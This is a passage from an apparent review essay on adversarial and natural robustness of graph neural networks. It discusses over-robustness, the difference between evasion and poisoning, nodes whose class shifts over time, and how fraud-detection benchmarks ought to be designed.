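A node's label can reasonably be treated as fixed when its edges change. A paper about genetics, for example, is still about genetics after somebody adds three false citations to it. *Structural Alignment* models graph data this way, assuming that classes come first and that both features and edges depend on them. In the CSBM graphs, too, a coin toss decides a node's class before it has any edges, so an edge added later changes the best guess about the class but not the class itself. On this view, a prediction that follows the false edges is wrong, even if no classifier could have done better with the same graph.

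On this view, the objection separates avoidable errors from unavoidable ones, though both are still errors. The Bayes classifier's nine-point gap consists entirely of errors it couldn't have avoided without knowing about the attack, so a GCN should be faulted only for the part of its loss beyond such a baseline.

Nobody knows how large that part is on Cora, because computing the Bayes classifier would require knowing the process that generated the graph. Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the predictions that are hardest to change on real graphs are over-robust. Their results also make the objection less important in practice. Under GR-BCD, less than 4% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Strong attacks ranked models in nearly the same order with or without correcting for over-robustness, though weak attacks gave misleading rankings.

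Which view is right depends on what the label means. A paper's subject doesn't depend on its citations, so the fixed-label view seems right for the citation graphs in most of these experiments. But if the label is a person's community, defined by the people they deal with, changing enough edges changes the label.

### What evasion and poisoning each show

The models above had fixed weights when the edges changed, except for the methods built for transfer, which can also train on the new graph. The tests on fixed models therefore measure evasion. If a fixed model changes its prediction for a node after a nearby edge changes, the prediction depended on that part of the graph. So an evasion gap is evidence about what the trained model uses, within the limits above.

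A poisoning gap doesn't support the same conclusion. In Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swap test, a GCN with corrupted weights misclassified nodes whose neighbours were all genuine. Such errors show that training treats the neighbourhoods of the labelled nodes as correct examples. A feature-only classifier, which uses no neighbours, would also lose accuracy if somebody corrupted the features of its training nodes.

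Part of the reliance comes from the training objective. Ness and colleagues left the layers that combine neighbours unchanged and retrained only the classifier on top, which does not take the graph as input, using a loss that gives more weight to whichever homophily group has the largest errors. On PubMed's low-homophily nodes, the GCN's macro-F1 rose from 0.512 to 0.620, close to the 0.634 it reached when they retrained the whole model. GraphSAGE's rose from 0.532 to 0.688, compared with 0.694 when they retrained the whole model.

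The combined representations therefore still contained much of the information needed to classify these nodes, but the original classifier used it poorly. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and 74% of PubMed's nodes have at least three quarters of their neighbours in their own class, so relying on neighbours lowers that average. When retraining improved scores on the unusual nodes, it often lowered scores on the others. It also needed the true classes of each node's neighbours to form the groups, which a real system wouldn't have.

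### Natural errors

If errors in a graph are independent of each other, the random control is the relevant comparison, and a GCN's loss of about one point at 5% is reassuring.

Natural changes are often not independent, and they can occur without any false edges. In *Chasing Label Shifters*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied nodes whose class changes over time, such as a researcher who moves to another field while most co-authors stay in the old one. Across three datasets, the seven GNNs they tested, all built for changing graphs, were up to 50 points less accurate on nodes that had just changed class than on nodes that hadn't.

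On a graph of music listeners labelled by their favourite of five genres, up to 76% of the errors on listeners whose favourite had changed were predictions of the old genre. If the errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong genres, the figure would have been 25%. Errors were most common where most of a node's earlier neighbours had shared its old class and few of its current neighbours shared its new one. How much the node's own features had changed made hardly any difference.

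This is close to what we would expect from models that rely on neighbours. But the models also carry information forward from earlier times, so some of the preference for the old label could come from a node's own past. They also aren't plain GCN or GraphSAGE models.

Even a small number of such errors can matter. One of the datasets links social media users who read the same news article in the same week and labels each user by whether most of what they read was fabricated. Only about 4% of users change class from one week to the next. But the real-news neighbours of a user who had just switched to fake news were twice as likely to switch as those of a long-standing fake-news reader. A moderator would therefore most want to find the users who have just switched, and these are the nodes that the models classify worst.

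### Fraud and other real adversaries

In fraud detection, the random control is a poor measure of risk because fraudsters don't choose their connections by chance. Setting the attack budget as a percentage of the whole graph's edges is also unsuitable, because a fraudster usually controls only one or a few accounts. The relevant test is to flip a handful of edges at a chosen node, as in Ngo and colleagues' targeted experiments.

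When a fraudster links to honest accounts as camouflage, the correct label is still "fraudster", so every changed prediction is an error and the best model ignores the new links. The attack requires some knowledge of the graph and of how the model responds, so real fraudsters may do less damage than the experiments suggest, at least until they learn by trial and error which links work.

An adversary who takes over an honest account creates the opposite problem, because the account's correct label changes while its old connections remain those of an honest user. A model that relies on those connections, or one trained to ignore changes in the edges, may still classify the account as honest. Gosch and colleagues describe label propagation as a defence here, since it makes predictions more responsive to new connections with known offenders. That responsiveness also helps the camouflaged fraudster,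 who adds connections to honest users. A test of a fraud detector therefore needs some altered graphs on which the label should stay the same and others on which it should change, but standard robustness benchmarks contain only the first kind.
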